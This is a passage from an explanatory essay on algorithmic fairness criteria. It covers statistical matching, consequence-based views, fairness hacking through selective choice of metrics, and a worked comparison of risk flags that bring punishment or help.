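In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) keeps both standards but revises them to apply after statistical matching, which pairs members of one group with similar members of the other.

For example, suppose Tool 3 flags benefit claims with inconsistent records. In both groups, 60% of flagged claims and 10% of unflagged claims are fraudulent. Group A has 800 claimants with inconsistent records and 200 without, while Group B has 200 with and 800 without. An auditor can match 200 claimants of each kind from each group, which gives two groups of 400.

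| | A, everyone | B, everyone | A, matched | B, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| **PPV** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **NPV** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **FPR** | 64% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| **FNR** | 4% | 40% | 14% | 14% |

The conflict disappears because matching makes the base rates equal. The revised criteria can still detect unfairness. For example, if inconsistent records meant fraud 60% of the time in group A but only 40% in group B, the matched groups would have different PPVs.

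To use this method, the auditor must know which characteristics to match on, and the records must describe them accurately. If the auditor leaves out something that predicts fraud, the matched groups may still have different base rates, and the conflict returns. Matching on too much can hide unfairness. If group A's records are inconsistent because officials lose more of its paperwork, an auditor who matches on inconsistency treats the officials' failure as a legitimate difference between claimants.

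The matched sample also leaves out 600 of the 800 people flagged in group A, because nobody comparable is left in B. Most of the honest claimants the tool wrongly flagged are among those 600. Matching helps establish whether the tool treats similar people alike, but those claimants may care more about why so many people like them look suspicious.

### Judging decisions by their consequences

Scores and labels affect people only when someone acts on them. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) therefore argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, not of the prediction. A bank's loan decision, for instance, depends on the interest rate as well as the chance of repayment. If a default costs the bank the whole loan, the bank breaks even at a 95% chance of repayment when it charges 5% interest, and at an 83% chance when it charges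 20%. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gets a loan only at the higher rate. The bank's error rates would therefore change with the interest rate, even if its predictions stayed the same.

Scantamburlo and colleagues still hold the people who build the model responsible for making meaningful predictions and for giving decision-makers the information needed to check fairness. The decision-makers are responsible for what happens next.

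Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair misses the point, because their statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. He says an assessment of harm has to include the organisation that uses the system and the politics around it. Penn and Patty (2026) argue that equal error rates may benefit one group and predictive parity another, and that neither criterion accounts for whose mistakes do more harm or how people will respond.

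Hedden also accepts that a fair predictor can have bad effects, but suggests that the remedy may be to change something other than the predictor. He compares this to a charge for driving in a crowded city, which takes a larger share of income from poorer drivers. The city could drop the charge, or keep it and cut taxes for people on low incomes. This solution is limited because a company that sells risk scores cannot change taxes or reform the police. Hedden accepts that when nobody is likely to fix the wider problem, there can be good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it.

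Statistical criteria can still be useful on this view. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that the main problems with them come from a misunderstanding. Developers and auditors usually treat a criterion as a necessary or a sufficient condition for fairness, but it is better understood as evidence. An auditor who finds a gap would then ask how likely it would be if there were bias and if there were not. A gap in FPR is weak evidence of bias if a difference in base rates would have produced it anyway, and stronger evidence if it remains among people with similar records.

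A system's consequences are harder to measure than four fractions, and people disagree about how to weigh them. An operator can nearly always point to some benefit. A fixed criterion is cruder, but an outsider can check whether the system meets it.

### Choosing a measure to look fair

Fixed criteria can also be abused if the operator picks one after seeing the results. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) demonstrate this with a model that predicts patients' use of medical care from a US health survey. They compared Black and white patients on 12 measures. Four indicated bias against white patients and eight indicated bias against Black patients. When they compared widowed patients with other patients, the split was two to ten. By reporting only one measure, someone could have made the model look biased against either group in each comparison.

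In a simulation, a system was made 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other. Three of the 12 measures still showed no significant difference. One was the difference in base rates, which does not depend on the system's predictions. Another was the average of the gaps in TPR and FPR, where large gaps can cancel out. If the TPR is 90% in one group and 20% in the other, while the FPR is 10% and 80%, the average gap is zero.

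An operator can also keep one measure and choose which groups to compare. The health survey had 134 yes-or-no characteristics, and with that many comparisons some gaps will appear by chance. Meding and Hagendorff recommend wider margins of error to allow for this. That protects against false accusations, but it can also help an operator dismiss a real gap. The TPR gap by race was 12 percentage points, which was statistically significant on its own but not after the correction for 134 comparisons. The correction seems too severe for race, because an auditor would think to check race without first searching the data for gaps.

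Their better suggestion is to choose and justify the groups and the measure before seeing any results, ideally in a public plan. They are less sure whether to publish every measure, because contradictory results can confuse readers but publishing them all makes selective reporting harder. For a public agency, publishing the four counts for each group would mostly solve this problem, because anyone could then calculate whichever rates they thought mattered.

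### A flag that brings punishment and a flag that brings help

The positions are easier to compare when applied to a specific decision. Suppose a flag from Tool 2 adds a year to a convicted person's sentence because the tool predicts that they will reoffend. Now suppose the flag instead gives them a place on a scheme that helps people find housing and work, and that the scheme benefits only those who would otherwise reoffend. In both groups, 80% of flagged people and 5% of unflagged people would reoffend. The FPR is 24% in A and 5% in B, and the FNR is 4% in A and 20% in B.

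| Position | Flag adds a year in prison | Flag brings help |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal predictive values** | Keep Tool 2 | Keep Tool 2 |
| **Calibration and one cut-off** | Keep it if an 80% risk justifies the extra year | Keep it if a 5% chance of need is too low to justify help |
| **Equal error rates** | Punish fewer people in A, or more in B | Help more people in B, or fewer in A |
| **Error ratios as a warning** | Check A's records for bias and look for better predictors | Find out why the tool misses more people in B |
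| **Matched groups** | Keep it if similar people get similar results | Keep it if similar people get similar results |
| **Consequences** | Ask whether longer sentences do any good | Compare the cost of wider help with the harm of missing people |

In the punishment case, the obvious complaint comes from people in A who would not reoffend, because they are almost five times as likely to get an extra year as people in B who would not reoffend. But requiring equal FPRs is a poor way to fix this, because the criterion alone gives no reason to prefer lowering A's FPR to raising B's. With no better information, a court could lower A's FPR to 5% by sparing 475 of the 600 flagged people at random, 380 of whom would reoffend. It could also raise B's FPR to 24% by punishing 160 unflagged people at random, 152 of them needlessly.

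Long's formula can also resolve the conflict. Hellman cites the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a needless year in prison is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. Tool 2's flags are only 80% reliable, so nobody in either group should get the extra year. Dropping the policy also removes the gap in FPR.

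Long's best argument against equal FPRs is the case in which a prediction is used to help people. In his version, defendants at high risk of rearrest receive a cash payment. Equalizing the FPRs would mean raising the cut-off for Black defendants, the disadvantaged group that the rule seemed to protect, and so refusing some of them money that equally risky white defendants receive.

Someone who puts error rates first can reasonably answer that FPR is the wrong error rate here, because people who need help and miss out have more to complain about than people who get help they do not need. The tool misses 20% of those who need help in B and 4% in A. But the scheme could also equalize FNRs pointlessly, by dropping a random 100 of the 600 people it helps in A, 80 of whom need it, without helping anyone else in B. To bring B's FNR down to 4% without better information, it would have to offer 640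 more places at random to reach 32 people who need them.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a place. If failing to help someone in need is at least 19 times as bad as wasting a place, the cut-off is 5% or less and the scheme should help everyone. If places are too expensive for that, better information about people in B would do more good than a lottery.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. This principle helps to explain why the two cases feel different. To apply it, we must decide what justifies the outcome. If only what a person actually does can justify punishment, the comparison is among people who would not reoffend, which makes the FPR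 important. If need justifies help, the comparison is among people who need it, which makes the FNR important. But if a person's risk is enough to justify the decision, as it arguably is for an insurance premium or a medical check, the comparison is among people at the same risk, and a calibrated score with one cut-off treats them equally.
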